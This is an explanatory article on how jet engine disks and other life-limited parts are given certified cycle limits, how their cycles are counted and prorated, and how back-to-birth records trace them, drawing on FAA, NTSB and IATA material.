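# Cycle counting and back-to-birth records for life-limited jet engine parts

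## Why engine disks are retired by count

A life-limited part is an aircraft part that an airline must take out of service at a fixed limit, usually a number of flight cycles, because its failure could endanger the aircraft. A flight cycle is normally one flight, counted from engine start through take-off to shutdown. Most life-limited parts are inside jet engines. The best known are the disks, the heavy rotating hubs that hold the fan, compressor and turbine blades. Once a disk reaches its certified life limit, the number of cycles approved for its type of part, the airline must retire it, however good it looks.

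Safety depends partly on record-keeping. Nothing on the surface of a disk shows how many flights it has made, so someone has to keep count, often over many years and across several engines with different owners. The documents that account for a part's cycles from manufacture to the present make up its back-to-birth record.

### What a flight does to a disk

In a jet engine, the compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas drives a turbine, which turns the compressor and the fan at the front. Each ring of blades sits in the rim of a disk. As the disk spins at thousands of revolutions a minute, dozens of blades pull outward on it, and its body carries that load to the hub. At take-off, the thin rim of a turbine disk, close to the hot gas, warms and expands faster than the thick hub, which stretches the metal around the central hole, called the bore. The stresses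 from spinning and heating add up at the bore, so starting and stopping the engine normally stresses a disk most there, according to *Origins of and Damages Caused by Rotor Fragments*, a chapter on engine safety hosted by Graz University of Technology.

When the crew shuts the engine down after landing, the disk stops and cools, and most of its stress disappears. Each flight therefore puts the disk through one large swing of stress, from near zero to a peak and back, with smaller swings within it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (2009) lists the segments that a complete cycle may include: start, idle, taxi, take-off, climb, cruise, approach, landing, reverse thrust and shutdown. Hours of steady cruise change the stress little, so, to a first approximation, a one-hour flight uses up as much of a disk's life as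 an ocean crossing, and cycles are a better unit than hours.

Metal that easily survives one large swing in stress can fail after many thousands. Engineers call this low-cycle fatigue, to distinguish it from cracking caused by the millions of small swings that vibration produces. It begins where the disk's shape concentrates stress, such as at the bore, a bolt hole or the slots that hold the blades. The metal there yields slightly on each flight and does not fully recover. For most of the disk's life, an inspector could not detect this damage, but eventually it joins up into a crack. Every flight then pulls the crack open and lengthens it, by increasing amounts because a longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip. When the remaining metal can no longer carry the load, the disk breaks all at once. Stresses near the hub are so high that even a short crack there can split the disk in half,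 according to TU Graz.

The FAA treats a crack as having started when it is about 0.030 inches long and 0.015 inches deep (0.76 by 0.38 millimetres). The life limit of a rotating part is the smallest number of flight cycles that would start a crack of that size. The manufacturer calculates this limit from stress analysis and tests. If the calculation is right and the metal is sound, a disk retired on time has no detectable crack.

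### A broken blade and a burst disk

Engines sometimes lose blades to birds, ice and fatigue, and US rules require the casing to contain the damage. The FAA's *Turbine Engine Rotor Blade Containment/Durability* (1990) describes how a manufacturer can prove that it does. The manufacturer picks the blade that would test the casing hardest and releases it with the engine at its maximum permitted speed and worst operating temperatures. Nobody may touch the controls for at least 15 seconds after the first sign of trouble, to allow for the time a crew would need to react. The engine normally fails the test if a fragment gets through the casing, a fire starts or an engine mount breaks. The damage still counts as contained if pieces fly out of the inlet or exhaust, as long as none comes through the engine structure.

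In an uncontained failure, high-energy rotating parts escape through the engine casing. When fan blades broke in an engine of United Airlines Flight 328 in February 2021, much of the outer structure around the engine fell off. But the head of the US accident investigation agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), did not class the failure as uncontained because the containment ring had held the parts, FlightGlobal reported. Passing a certification test does not guarantee that a failure in service will follow the same course. In another fan-blade accident, the NTSB found significant differences from the certification tests, as the fragments that went forward into the inlet had a greater total mass and took a different path.

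There is no such test for disks. A casing strong enough to hold the pieces of a burst disk would weigh too much, so regulators do not require one, and TU Graz concludes that disk failures must be considerably rarer than blade failures. An intact disk holds all its energy as spin. When it breaks, each piece flies off in a straight line and carries some of that energy with it. For a flat disk of even thickness, the energy of a piece's straight-line motion is proportional to sin²(θ/2)/θ, where θ is the angle the piece spans in radians. This is zero for the whole disk and greatest at about 133 degrees, the angle TU Graz gives for the most dangerous fragment. The common picture of a disk bursting into three is close to this worst case, because a 120-degree piece comes within about one per cent of the maximum.

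A fragment of a burst disk can cut hydraulic lines, fuel tanks, control cables or a neighboring engine. In a case the NTSB described in 1982, a low-pressure turbine rotor burst during take-off. Its fragments disabled two of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems and made the outboard slats on the right wing retract without a command from the crew. (Slats are panels on the front edge of a wing that add lift at low speed.) The aircraft was still on the runway, so the pilot could stop.

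Elsewhere on an aircraft, designers deal with dangerous failures by duplication, as with those three hydraulic systems, but they cannot sensibly fit a spare engine disk to take over when the first one bursts. According to *Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts (LLPs) Traceability* (2020), from the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), mandatory replacement times exist because a part must be removed before it can fail if the failure could be hazardous and a back-up is not reasonable.

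The general principle in the FAA's guidance on engine safety analysis is that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely the failure must be. For most systems, an engineer can try to show this with failure rates. For a disk, those rates would be guesswork, and the *Safety analysis* section of the Code of Federal Regulations allows a manufacturer to rely instead on prescribed integrity rules, including the rule on life-limited parts. The manufacturer then uses a limit on the disk's cycles in place of a calculated probability of failure.

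Whether a part falls under the rule depends on what would happen if it broke. When the FAA extended the rule to some parts that do not rotate, such as high-pressure casings, American Airlines objected that casings very rarely rupture. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Aircraft Engine Standards for Engine Life-Limited Parts* (2007) responds that parts are listed for the possible consequences of a failure, regardless of how probable it is. American had a point about cost, but a low failure rate does not show that parts of this kind can go without a life limit, since the rate may be low because of the controls that come with one.

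### Retirement by count and replacement on condition

Airlines run many other parts "on condition", which means a mechanic inspects or measures each part at intervals and it stays in service as long as it meets the standard. Each part is therefore used for about as long as it is fit for service. Retirement by count is more wasteful. The limit is set for the weakest disk the manufacturer expects to make, so most disks are scrapped with useful life left.

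Engine disks are retired by count, despite the waste, because inspection may not catch a fatigue crack in time. Until a crack forms, a disk near its limit and a new one may look alike under any inspection, so condition gives no warning during most of the disk's life. Once a crack exists, an inspector has to find a flaw less than a millimetre long, perhaps deep in the bore, which can't be inspected without taking the engine apart. Shop visits may be thousands of flights apart, so a crack too small to see at one visit can reach its critical length before the next. If the disk then breaks, the casing can't hold the fragments, and there is no second disk to take over.

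Inspectors also miss defects, and it may be unclear afterwards whether an inspection could have found them. According to the NTSB accident report on the fan blade, damage to the coating on the blade's root should have triggered an overhaul within 50 cycles. That overhaul would have included a fluorescent penetrant inspection, in which a technician applies a glowing dye that seeps into cracks and shows up under ultraviolet light. The investigators could not determine whether the cracks would have been large enough for the dye to reveal when the coating damage first became visible. This case involved a blade, not a disk, and one case is little evidence of how often the technique fails. But regulators would face the same kind of doubt if disks flew on condition, meaning for as long as they passed inspection.

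US policy accordingly does not allow a cracked disk to stay in service, even if somebody has judged it safe for a while longer. Since 2007 manufacturers have had to assess how flaws might grow in a life-limited part, but the FAA made clear that this requirement does not permit the use of cracked rotor parts. The rules are less strict for static parts, so the life limit of a casing may include part of the time that a crack would take to grow.

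Disks still need inspection because a cycle count protects only against wear that the manufacturer foresaw, in a disk that was sound when new and has not been damaged since. The FAA reported that most uncontained failures trace back to flaws in material, manufacture, or operation and maintenance. The disk failure that brought down United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989, for example, began at a flaw formed when the metal was melted. For 1984 to 1989, the agency put the rate of uncontained failures from material, manufacturing and maintenance flaws at 1.2 per 10 million flights, or about three a year. These figures are consistent with the view that life limits work well against ordinary fatigue, but they cannot prove it because no one has run a comparable fleet without limits.

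### The part, its limit and its count

To retire a disk on time, an airline needs to know which disk it has, its cycle limit, and how many cycles it has used. The disk's remaining life is the limit minus the cycles used. An error in any of the three facts can make this figure wrong, with no visible sign on the metal.

Each disk is identified by its serial number, which the manufacturer has to mark on the part. The serial number stays with the disk for life, but the part number, which identifies the type of part, may change when a shop modifies the disk. The limit is set for the type of part and can also depend on the thrust rating, the maximum thrust at which the engine is approved to run, so the same disk may have a lower limit in one engine than in another. The limit applies to cycles since new, which are all the cycles the disk has gone through since manufacture, in every engine it has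 been in. The engine's own total can't be used instead, because shops move disks between engines. This record-keeping is inexpensive by aviation's standards. The FAA estimated that tracking one additional part costs $100 per engine removal, for two hours of staff time at $50 an hour.

The people who keep these facts have different stakes in them. The value of a used disk depends on the cycles it has left, so a lower count is worth money to whoever is selling. IATA sets out the interests:

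- The manufacturer has to show that its parts are safe, and it earns more when airlines buy new ones.
- The airline flies the disk and records its cycles. It often prefers used disks, which cost less and may have just enough life for the period it has in mind.
- The lessor owns the aircraft or the engine and rents it out. It wants disks with clean papers, which it can lease or sell again without delay.
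- The repair shop takes engines apart and rebuilds them on behalf of its customers, though it can have a commercial interest of its own where it sells maintenance at a price per flying hour.
- The parts trader buys used engines and parts cheaply and sells the pieces for as much as it can get.

IATA represents the airlines, so its remark that manufacturers criticise the used-parts market to make up for lost revenue may reflect their interests. The regulators, the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, approve the limits and oversee the companies, but they do not keep the running count for each disk.

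These parties exchange most of the information in two documents. The status sheet, or "disk sheet" in the trade, is a signed list of the life-limited parts in one engine. IATA's version gives the engine's model, serial number and thrust rating. For each part, it gives the part and serial numbers, the cycles since new and the limit at each thrust rating the part has flown at, and the cycles remaining at the current rating. An airline issues a sheet when an engine or a disk leaves its fleet. IATA also wants one at the start and one at the end of every shop visit, so that a reader can see which disks went in and which came out.

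An approved organisation uses an authorised release certificate, EASA Form 1 or FAA Form 8130-3, to certify a part for release, either as new or after work such as a repair or modification. A disk bought as a loose spare normally comes with its own certificate. A disk delivered inside a new engine often does not, and the engine's delivery papers, which list it by serial number at zero cycles, serve as its birth document. A release certificate may also state the cycles used, but the signer is chiefly vouching for the part and the work on the day of signing, and has usually taken the count from someone else's status sheet.

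A hypothetical disk with a limit of 20,000 cycles shows how the records follow a part. A forge presses the disk from a titanium billet, and the manufacturer machines it, marks it with a serial number and builds it into a new engine. A lessor buys the engine and leases it to an airline, which flies it 9,400 times and, at the end of the lease, signs a status sheet showing 10,600 cycles remaining. The lessor then has the engine broken up. A repair shop removes the disk, inspects it and issues a release certificate, and a trader sells it to a second airline, which installs it in a different engine with its own history. By the next shop visit, the disk has made 10,100 more flights, for a total of 19,500 cycles. At five flights a day, it would use the last 500 in about 100 days. Opening the engine again so soon would cost more than those cycles are worth, so the airline tells the shop to remove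 the disk and cut it up, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

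## Setting the certified life limit

The 20,000-cycle limit in that hypothetical case would have come from a series of calculations that starts with a typical flight and ends with a number in the engine manual. Each calculation uses the result of the one before, so a wrong assumption about how airlines fly affects the limit. Manufacturers use different methods, and the FAA must approve each one before they use it.

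### From a flight to a stress

The manufacturer starts with a flight profile, which sets out the power the engine must deliver at each moment from start to shutdown. Because the engine has not yet entered service, the manufacturer predicts how it will be flown, with help from the aircraft's maker and likely customers. The FAA asks for conservative profiles that assume realistic use of full power. If the manufacturer sets every variable at its most damaging value, it needs little evidence about actual operations. Modeling typical flights more closely can justify a longer limit but requires more evidence that airlines fly that way.

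Engineers use the profile to calculate the shaft speeds, pressures and gas temperatures inside the engine for each part of the flight. They allow for small differences between engines and for wear between overhauls, because a worn engine has to run hotter to give the same thrust. They also allow for hot days, high airports, and starts with the engine cold or still warm from the last flight.

Most of a disk lies outside the main gas stream, in cavities that cooling air flows through, so engineers calculate the metal's temperature from how much air reaches each cavity and how much hot gas leaks in. They have to do this for the whole flight because the worst stress may last only a short time. They then check the calculated temperatures against measurements on development engines.

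Once the engineers know the speeds and temperatures, they divide a computer model of the disk into small elements and calculate the stress and strain in each one throughout the flight. They look most closely at the places where stress concentrates. The place with the shortest calculated life sets the limit for the whole disk, even if the rest of the metal could last much longer.

The front fan disk of General Electric's CF6-6, the type of engine that failed on United 232, shows how stress varies within one piece of metal. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) describes the disk as a titanium forging about 32 inches (81 centimetres) across that weighs 370 pounds (168 kilograms). Its rim is about 5 inches thick, the web inside the rim 0.75 inches, and the bore, around an 11-inch central hole, about 3 inches. The blades pull outward on the rim, so the stress there is mainly radial.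 Radial stress generally falls towards the centre and reaches zero at the edge of the hole, where there is no metal further in to pull against. Hoop stress, which runs around the disk like the tension in a barrel's band, is greatest at the hole. A conical arm behind the web connects the disk to the shaft and stiffens the rear of the disk, so the hoop stress peaks at the front corner of the bore.

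### From a stress to a number of cycles

To calculate a part's life from the stress on it, the manufacturer needs fatigue data for the alloy. Technicians load and unload samples of the metal until they crack, then repeat the test at other strains and temperatures. The FAA expects the data to reflect production-grade metal and production methods, since forging and machining can change how well an alloy resists fatigue. It also expects tests that hold the load for a while, because hot metal under a steady load slowly stretches, or creeps, which can shorten its fatigue life.

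Small errors in stress cause large errors in predicted life because fatigue life falls steeply as stress rises. The stress from spinning rises with the square of the speed. If, for illustration, life falls with the fifth power of stress and the stress from heating is ignored, a disk that turns 3 per cent faster at take-off than in the assumed profile carries about 6 per cent more stress and loses about a quarter of its life.

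Even disks of the same design, flown in the same way, do not crack after the same number of flights. The spread is so wide that engineers usually work with the logarithm of the life, which roughly follows a bell curve. If a typical disk cracks after N cycles, and the natural logarithm of the life has a standard deviation of σ, about 1 disk in 740 will crack before

N × e^(−3σ) cycles.

The FAA accepts this figure, or the life that 1 disk in 1,000 fails to reach, as the basis for a limit. For σ = 0.37, it is one third of the typical life. A "cracked" disk here is one with the small crack described earlier, so the method allows a slight chance of such a crack at retirement. The chance of a burst should be much lower because the crack would still have to grow.

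Laboratory samples can't reproduce everything about a finished disk, so manufacturers also test whole disks. In a spin test, a rig repeatedly speeds a disk up and slows it down, and the engineers try to match the stresses and temperatures at the critical location to those in an engine. If the disk bursts, they can estimate when the crack started from crack-growth calculations or marks on the broken surface, or they can count only the cycles up to the last inspection that found no crack. They must also correct for any difference between the rig and the engine, and for scatter, since the few disks tested may all happen to be strong ones.

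The result is the disk's safe life, and the whole method is called the safe-life method. The FAA can approve a shorter life if it has doubts about the manufacturer's methods or experience. Its guidance calls for a limit even when the part's calculated life is longer than the aircraft's, so that airlines record the part's use.

### How 54,000 cycles became 18,000

For the CF6-6 fan disk, the last step was simple arithmetic. In the NTSB's figures, the prediction was 54,000 cycles without crack initiation, and a factor of one third gave the limit:

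54,000 × 1/3 = 18,000 cycles.

The protection the factor gave depends on the scatter. If the life of a typical disk was 54,000 cycles and σ was 0.25, only about 1 sound disk in 180,000 would have cracked within 18,000 cycles. If σ was 0.5, about 1 in 70 would have. A fixed fraction can therefore be very cautious for one alloy and too generous for another, so it is better to estimate the scatter from test data, as the FAA now expects.

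Whatever the scatter, the calculation assumed metal free of defects. If manufacturing leaves a crack-like flaw, the 54,000 flights needed to start a crack no longer apply, and the disk's life is only the time the crack takes to grow. A larger safety factor would then help only if it happened to retire the disk before the crack reached its critical length. The disk on Flight 232 contained such a flaw and broke before its limit.

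The FAA acknowledges that manufacturers historically assumed parts had no such flaws when setting life limits. They relied on factory inspections and design margins to deal with any that did occur.

### The US rule and its three plans

The current US rule, 14 CFR 33.70, dates from 2007. It kept the old basis for the limit on rotating parts and added a requirement to assess undetected flaws. Manufacturers must also have three linked plans for every life-limited part.

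- The engineering plan contains the assumptions, data and tests behind the limit. It also says how the manufacturer will check later that they still hold.
- The manufacturing plan identifies the steps in production on which the limit depends. An ordinary bolt hole may need only the standard drilling specification. If the calculated life relies on cold expansion, a treatment that strengthens the metal around a hole, the plan may have to specify that too. Nobody may change such a step without engineering approval.
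- The service management plan covers inspections, limits on repair, and the monitoring of flight profiles. It can also set out the airline's duty to keep records traceable to a particular engine and part.

The manufacturing plan matters because the stress calculation is based on the disk as designed, and the disk the factory makes may differ. When the FAA issued the rule, it cited industry data in which manufacturing flaws accounted for about 40 per cent of recent cases of cracked or broken rotors.

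Rolls-Royce objected that the draft could be read as requiring manufacturers to define every repair process and share it with others. The FAA changed the text so that manufacturers must publish the limits on repairs but not the processes.

The European counterpart is CS-E 515, which calls life-limited parts engine critical parts. Regulators and industry on both sides of the Atlantic had been working on common requirements since 1989, and a manufacturer that wanted to sell in both markets had to meet both sets of rules. The FAA estimated that the US change would cost a total of $3.6 million from 2008 to 2050, and that preventing a single failure in that time would be worth $11.6 million. The case for the rule therefore depends on its preventing one failure in 43 years, which seems a modest assumption, though the FAA could not show that it would.

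### Allowing for flaws that nobody has found

Engine manufacturers must also assess damage tolerance, a part's ability to keep working with a flaw in it. After Flight 232, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require this assessment for engine parts whose fragments could seriously threaten an aircraft. The industry and the FAA developed a method for titanium, and the FAA published it in 2001.

The FAA's *Damage Tolerance for Material Anomalies in Titanium Life-Limited Turbine Engine Rotors* (2023) gives the current method for titanium. It covers hard alpha inclusions, hard and brittle regions that form while the metal is molten. Engineers divide the disk into zones by stress, with a thin layer of separate zones at the surface. For each zone, they calculate the smallest flaw that would grow into a fracture within the disk's service life. They treat every flaw as a sharp crack from the first flight,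 at the worst angle to the stress. The FAA's curves show the expected number of flaws above a given size in titanium that has passed the standard factory inspections.

Leaving out inspections in service, the calculation is roughly

failure rate per flight cycle ≈ (V₁n₁ + V₂n₂ + …) / L,

where V₁ is the volume of the first zone, n₁ is the expected number of dangerous flaws per unit of volume there, and L is the service life in cycles. If repair shops will inspect the disk during its life, the engineers lower the estimate by the chance of finding a crack in time.

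The FAA's target is at most 1 × 10⁻⁹ failures per flight cycle for one titanium component, and at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ for all the critical titanium rotors in an engine combined. An engine with eight such disks would therefore miss the engine target if every disk were at the component maximum. Over a life of 20,000 cycles, the component target equals 1 failure in 50,000 disks.

A separate circular, the FAA's *Damage Tolerance of Axial Blade Slot Features in High-Energy Turbine Engine Rotors*, covers damage to the slots that hold the blades. Most of this damage comes from cutting the slots, though some comes from fitting and removing blades. The more slots a disk has, the more likely it is that one of them is damaged. The target for slot damage is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ failures per component over its whole published service life. For a disk with a limit of 20,000 cycles, this equals the titanium target. For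 a limit of 10,000 cycles, the titanium target allows half as many failures per disk, while the slot target stays the same.

If a design falls short of its target life, the manufacturer can change the shape, the material or the factory process, add inspections, or lower the life limit. The choice is partly commercial, because a thicker bore adds weight to every flight and a lower limit means airlines have to buy disks more often.

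The targets are less exact than they look. The FAA uses them to compare designs, not to forecast how many disks will burst. It set the titanium target at a level the industry could achieve, expecting failures to fall to between a third and a tenth of the rate for 1990s designs. Manufacturers check their software by running it on a standard titanium ring, and the FAA accepts any result from 0.836 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.53 × 10⁻⁹ with in-service inspections included. The target for real components lies inside that range, so two acceptable programs could give different answers on whether the same disk meets it.

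The FAA said in 2023 that hard alpha had not cracked or broken any titanium rotor component since 1990. It is hard to say how much the risk calculation contributed to this record, because the calculation became FAA guidance only in 2001. By 1972, General Electric had already switched to a third round of vacuum melting for CF6-6 fan disks to dissolve more of these inclusions.

### Disks made from powder

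Some disks are made of nickel alloys that would not mix evenly if cast as large ingots. The manufacturer sprays the molten alloy into fine droplets, which quickly solidify into powder, and then presses the powder into a single piece under heat. Tiny pieces of ceramic break off the crucible and nozzle and end up in the powder. Sieves catch most of the larger ones, but a long thin piece may slip through lengthwise.

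Inclusions and pores come with the powder process, so the manufacturer cannot treat them as rare exceptions. Under the FAA's *Fatigue Life of Nickel Powder Rotating Life-Limited Parts* (2023), it calculates one life for cracks that begin in the grains of the alloy and others for cracks that begin at inclusions or pores, then declares the shortest as the life of the part.

The hardest part is allowing for very large inclusions, which few test samples will contain but which may well occur in the much larger volume of metal used in production. Engineers can pull many large bars until they break, measure the biggest inclusion on each broken surface, and use extreme value statistics to estimate how big an inclusion a larger volume might contain. The estimate extends beyond anything they have measured, and the FAA concedes that it is not clear what upper limit on size to use.

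### What each method can miss

The safe-life method can fail if one disk has a flaw, or if airlines work the whole fleet harder than assumed in the profile. Damage tolerance covers the flawed disk, but it relies on statistics about what flaws to expect, which come largely from flaws that inspectors have found and disks that have cracked. The calculation would leave out any new kind of flaw, introduced by a new alloy or machining process, for which there is no curve.

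The FAA acknowledges that it lacks data for some flaws and some parts of a disk, and it has an interim rule for surfaces in these cases. The manufacturer assumes a crack 0.030 inches long in the worst place and must show that the crack would take at least 3,000 flights, or half the certified life if that is less, to break the disk. For a disk with a limit of 18,000 cycles, the minimum is 3,000 flights. This margin is useful, but shop visits may be more than 3,000 flights apart.

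The assessment can also overestimate how many defects inspectors find. The FAA's detection rates come from well-controlled conditions, and in a busy shop the result may depend on the inspector's eyesight, attention and training. Many cracks in service have started where machining had distorted the grain of the metal, but the usual inspection methods may be of little use on new disks at the factory because no crack has formed yet.

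Adding inspections does not necessarily solve this. In the FAA's data, maintenance work caused uncontained failures at about the same rate as material and manufacturing flaws. The agency concluded that extra inspections might bring no net benefit unless they fit into the engine's regular maintenance, presumably because each time a shop takes an engine apart, it may damage a disk or reinstall it incorrectly.

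For these reasons, the FAA uses damage tolerance to supplement the safe-life method, not to replace the limit. A manufacturer cannot extend a disk's limit because its calculated risk is low, but may have to retire the disk before it reaches its safe life if the risk is too high.

### Raising and lowering a limit

A certified limit can change while the disks are in service. The FAA tells manufacturers to check their assumptions regularly against actual flight profiles, maintenance findings, and detailed inspections of used disks, including retired ones. If repair shops report damage beyond the permitted size, the manufacturer must consider whether it could happen again. Unless it can show otherwise, the manufacturer must assume that new damage will occur at the most highly stressed point of the same feature.

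To raise a limit, the manufacturer needs evidence that cracks start later than it had calculated. This evidence might come from further spin tests, retired disks in good condition, or records of flights gentler than the original profile. The FAA must then approve the new limit.

The NTSB's account of the CF6-6 mentions an application to raise the fan disk's limit from 18,000 to 20,000 cycles. The change would have given airlines 11 per cent more flights from each disk and raised the limit from 33 to 37 per cent of the original prediction of 54,000 cycles. This is a fairly small reduction in margin for a sound disk, but a crack in a flawed disk would have had up to 2,000 more flights in which to grow. Evidence from sound disks would have been of little use in judging that risk.

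Limits come down when disks crack early, when flights turn out to be more severe than expected, or when a new analysis shows a higher risk. They can also come down when another part changes, since a heavier blade pulls harder on the disk and a redesigned seal may let less cooling air reach it. The FAA can make airlines apply a lower limit to parts already in service by issuing a binding order called an airworthiness directive. A disk listed with 2,000 cycles left on its last status sheet may then have none, even if it has not flown since.

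A cycle count shows how much life a part has left only when it is compared with the limit now in force. A CF6-6 fan disk with 15,000 cycles since new has 3,000 cycles left under a limit of 18,000, and would have 5,000 left under a limit of 20,000. If a new analysis cut the limit to 14,000, the same disk would be 1,000 cycles overdue for removal. An old status sheet may therefore give the right count but the wrong number of cycles remaining.

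The flight profile matters just as much, because it determines how much damage each cycle does. The FAA cites a change of ownership as an example of when an engine's use may change. If the new owner takes off with heavier loads or from hotter airports, each flight may use up more of the disk's life than the manufacturer allowed for. On the illustrative figures used earlier, running the disk 3 per cent faster at take-off would cut its life from 18,000 cycles to about 13,400. A disk flown that way from new would be past its safe life at 15,000 cycles, although its status sheet would still show 3,000 remaining.

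The FAA asks for a correction to the count in one case, when a crew uses an emergency rating. Some engines have these ratings so that they can run at higher speeds and temperatures than normal after another engine fails. The manufacturer may add extra cycles to a disk's record each time a crew uses one. Otherwise, a hard flight and an easy one may each add a single cycle, so the limit is safe only if the assumed flight profile was severe enough to cover both.

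## Counting cycles and working out what remains

On an airliner, one flight normally counts as one cycle. The rule is harder to apply to parachute planes, crop sprayers and helicopters, which may take off and land several times before the pilot stops the engine. Remaining life is also harder to calculate when a disk has flown at more than one thrust rating.

### From the flight log to the disk

*FLYING THE ENGINE* (Erlick, 2020) gives the traditional definition of a cycle for the TPE331, a small Honeywell turboprop: an engine start, a take-off and landing, and a shutdown. All of these must happen for a cycle to count.

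The crew enters each flight in the aircraft's log, and the airline's records staff add it to the total for every engine on the aircraft. For a disk in one of those engines, the calculation is

disk's cycles now = disk's cycles at installation + (engine's cycles now − engine's cycles at installation).

Suppose the second airline in the earlier example installed its used disk, with 9,400 cycles, in an engine with only 2,000. When the engine reaches 12,100 cycles, the disk has 9,400 + (12,100 − 2,000) = 19,500 cycles, which leaves 500 before its limit of 20,000. A clerk who recorded the engine's total as the disk's would show 7,900 remaining. If the engine had started with more cycles than the disk, the same mistake would lead the airline to scrap the disk early.

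IATA asks each operator for an operational history record so that later readers can repeat the subtraction. The record lists every installation and removal of the disk, the aircraft's and the engine's totals on each date, and the thrust ratings used.

### Ground runs, ferry flights and touch-and-go landings

Mechanics often run an engine on the ground after working on it. Under Erlick's definition, this adds no cycle because the aircraft does not take off. That is reasonable for a short run at low power, but a run at take-off power spins and heats a disk much as a take-off does. In a 1995 order on the CFM56-3, an engine used on older Boeing 737s, the FAA advised keeping maintenance runs within the limits of a lower thrust rating.

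A leasing company may have an aircraft flown between storage sites while no airline is renting it, and the usual airline records might not be kept. IATA wants a separate log of the hours, cycles and thrust rating for these flights, signed by the company responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness. The next operator then includes the flights in its own records.

The flight log is also not enough to count cycles when a crew uses one of the emergency ratings described earlier, because it shows one flight whether or not the rating was used. If, for illustration, the manufacturer counted one use as ten extra cycles and the crew forgot to report it, the records would show ten more cycles remaining than the disk really had.

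In a touch-and-go, usually a training exercise, the pilot lands and takes off again without stopping. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Honeywell International Inc. TPE331 Series Turboprop* (2006) counts this as a partial cycle on the TPE331 if the engine slows to ground idle. Fatigue depends on how much the disk slows down before it speeds up again.

### Counting partial cycles

A parachute plane may land, pick up another group of jumpers and take off again with its engine running. The turbine slows but does not stop or cool fully, so the swing in stress at the next take-off is smaller than after a cold start, but it still damages the turbine. Operators of the TPE331 used to ignore these extra flights and count one cycle for each start and shutdown. The FAA changed the rule in 2006, after several turbine rotors broke up in engines used this way.

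The FAA calls the traditional cycle a major cycle, and each extra landing and take-off before the shutdown a minor cycle. An investigation report from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, ATSB's *Engine failure involving de Havilland Canada DHC-2 Beaver, VH-AAX* (2023), gives Honeywell's formula for combining them between one start and the next shutdown:

equivalent cycles = 1 + d × (landings − 1).

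Here d is the damage fraction, the share of a major cycle's damage that Honeywell assigns to a minor one. For a longer period, the total is

shutdowns + d × (landings − shutdowns).

On a day with two shutdowns and five landings, the old method would add two cycles to each turbine wheel, a small disk that carries the blades. The formula gives these results for the TPE331-2:

| Turbine wheel | Damage fraction | Cycles for the day | Limit | Days to reach the limit |
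|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5,700 | about 1,630 |
| Second stage | 0.6 | 3.8 | 5,400 | about 1,420 |
| Third stage | 0.2 | 2.6 | 6,000 | about 2,310 |

The three wheels turn on the same shaft and make the same flights, yet each needs its own count.

Helicopter pilots also change power repeatedly without shutting down, and some engine manuals count each large drop and rise in power as a partial cycle. The FAA's *Airworthiness directives* on Honeywell's T53 helicopter engine imposed counting methods and reduced limits together, which makes sense because a limit means little unless operators count the same kind of cycle the manufacturer used to set it.

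To use such a formula, an operator must record starts and flights separately. The engine shop Covington Aircraft suggests that crop-spraying companies work out the number of flights from job records, since they know how many loads each job takes.

For some disks in the PT6A-60A, another turboprop, the cycle count is multiplied by a fixed factor. StandardAero's *PT6A-60A (BS 1024) ESN* (2026), an engine seller's parts list, shows the first power-turbine disk with 7,427 cycles since new, a limit of 30,000 and a "flight count factor" of 1.5. The disk has therefore used 7,427 × 1.5 = 11,140.5 cycles of its limit, and the list shows 18,859 remaining.

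StandardAero's *PT6A-60A (BS 1024) ESN* (2025), a list for another engine of the same type, already includes the factor in its column for cycles since new. The second power-turbine disk shows 12,783, which is 1.5 times the 8,522 shown for two of the compressor disks. The subtraction is correct in both lists, but a buyer who copied only the counts could easily miscalculate the cycles remaining. Assuming that the 7,427 in the 2026 list includes the factor would give 22,573 cycles remaining, which is 3,714 too many. Applying the factor again to the 12,783 in the 2025 list would give a result about 6,390 cycles too low.

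### A disk flown at more than one thrust rating

An airline cannot simply add up the cycles a disk has flown at different thrust ratings if the limit differs between them. It can work out what fraction of the disk's life each rating has used:

life used = (cycles at A ÷ limit at A) + (cycles at B ÷ limit at B) + …

The cycles remaining at a given rating are then (1 − life used) × the limit at that rating.

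Suppose a disk has a limit of 20,000 cycles at rating A and 15,000 at rating B, and has flown 8,000 cycles at A and 3,000 at B. The life used is

8,000/20,000 + 3,000/15,000 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The remaining 0.4 of the part's life equals 8,000 cycles at A or 6,000 at B. Subtracting all 11,000 cycles from 20,000 would give 9,000 at A, which is 1,000 too many. Subtracting them from 15,000 would give 4,000 at B, which is 2,000 too few but safe.

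The method assumes that every flight at a given rating uses the same share of life, regardless of when it takes place. This is an approximation, because the order of large and small loads can affect how quickly metal fatigues.

IFS's *Prorated life limits*, a manual for maintenance software, describes this method and notes that parts typically last longer at lower thrust. IATA's status sheet contains the figures needed to apply the method. Neither a software company nor a trade body can authorise it for a particular engine, so an airline must check that the manufacturer's approved limits allow it.

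The FAA has required a similar calculation for flight profiles. Rolls-Royce's RB211-535E4-B-37 engine originally had one profile and one set of limits, but recorded flight data showed airlines might have flown some engines harder than the profile allowed. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce plc Turbofan Engines* (2013) gave airlines 30 days to recalculate the lives of four types of rotating part, using Rolls-Royce's formulas for parts flown to more than one profile. The agency estimated that 95 of the 377 engines on the US register had flown to the harder profiles. The lost life would cost $77,672 or $204,981 per engine, depending on the profile.

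United Airlines asked for 90 days because it had 137 of these engines. The FAA refused, pointing out that airlines could have started when Rolls-Royce published the method in December 2012. But it let airlines keep a part in the engine past its reduced limit until the next shop visit, provided the part stayed within the old limit.

FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce plc Turbofan Engines* (2016) also reported that some RB211-535 engines might have flown beyond the profile their operators had assumed. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG Turbofan Engines* (2016) dealt with reduced limits for Tay engines flown to certain profiles.

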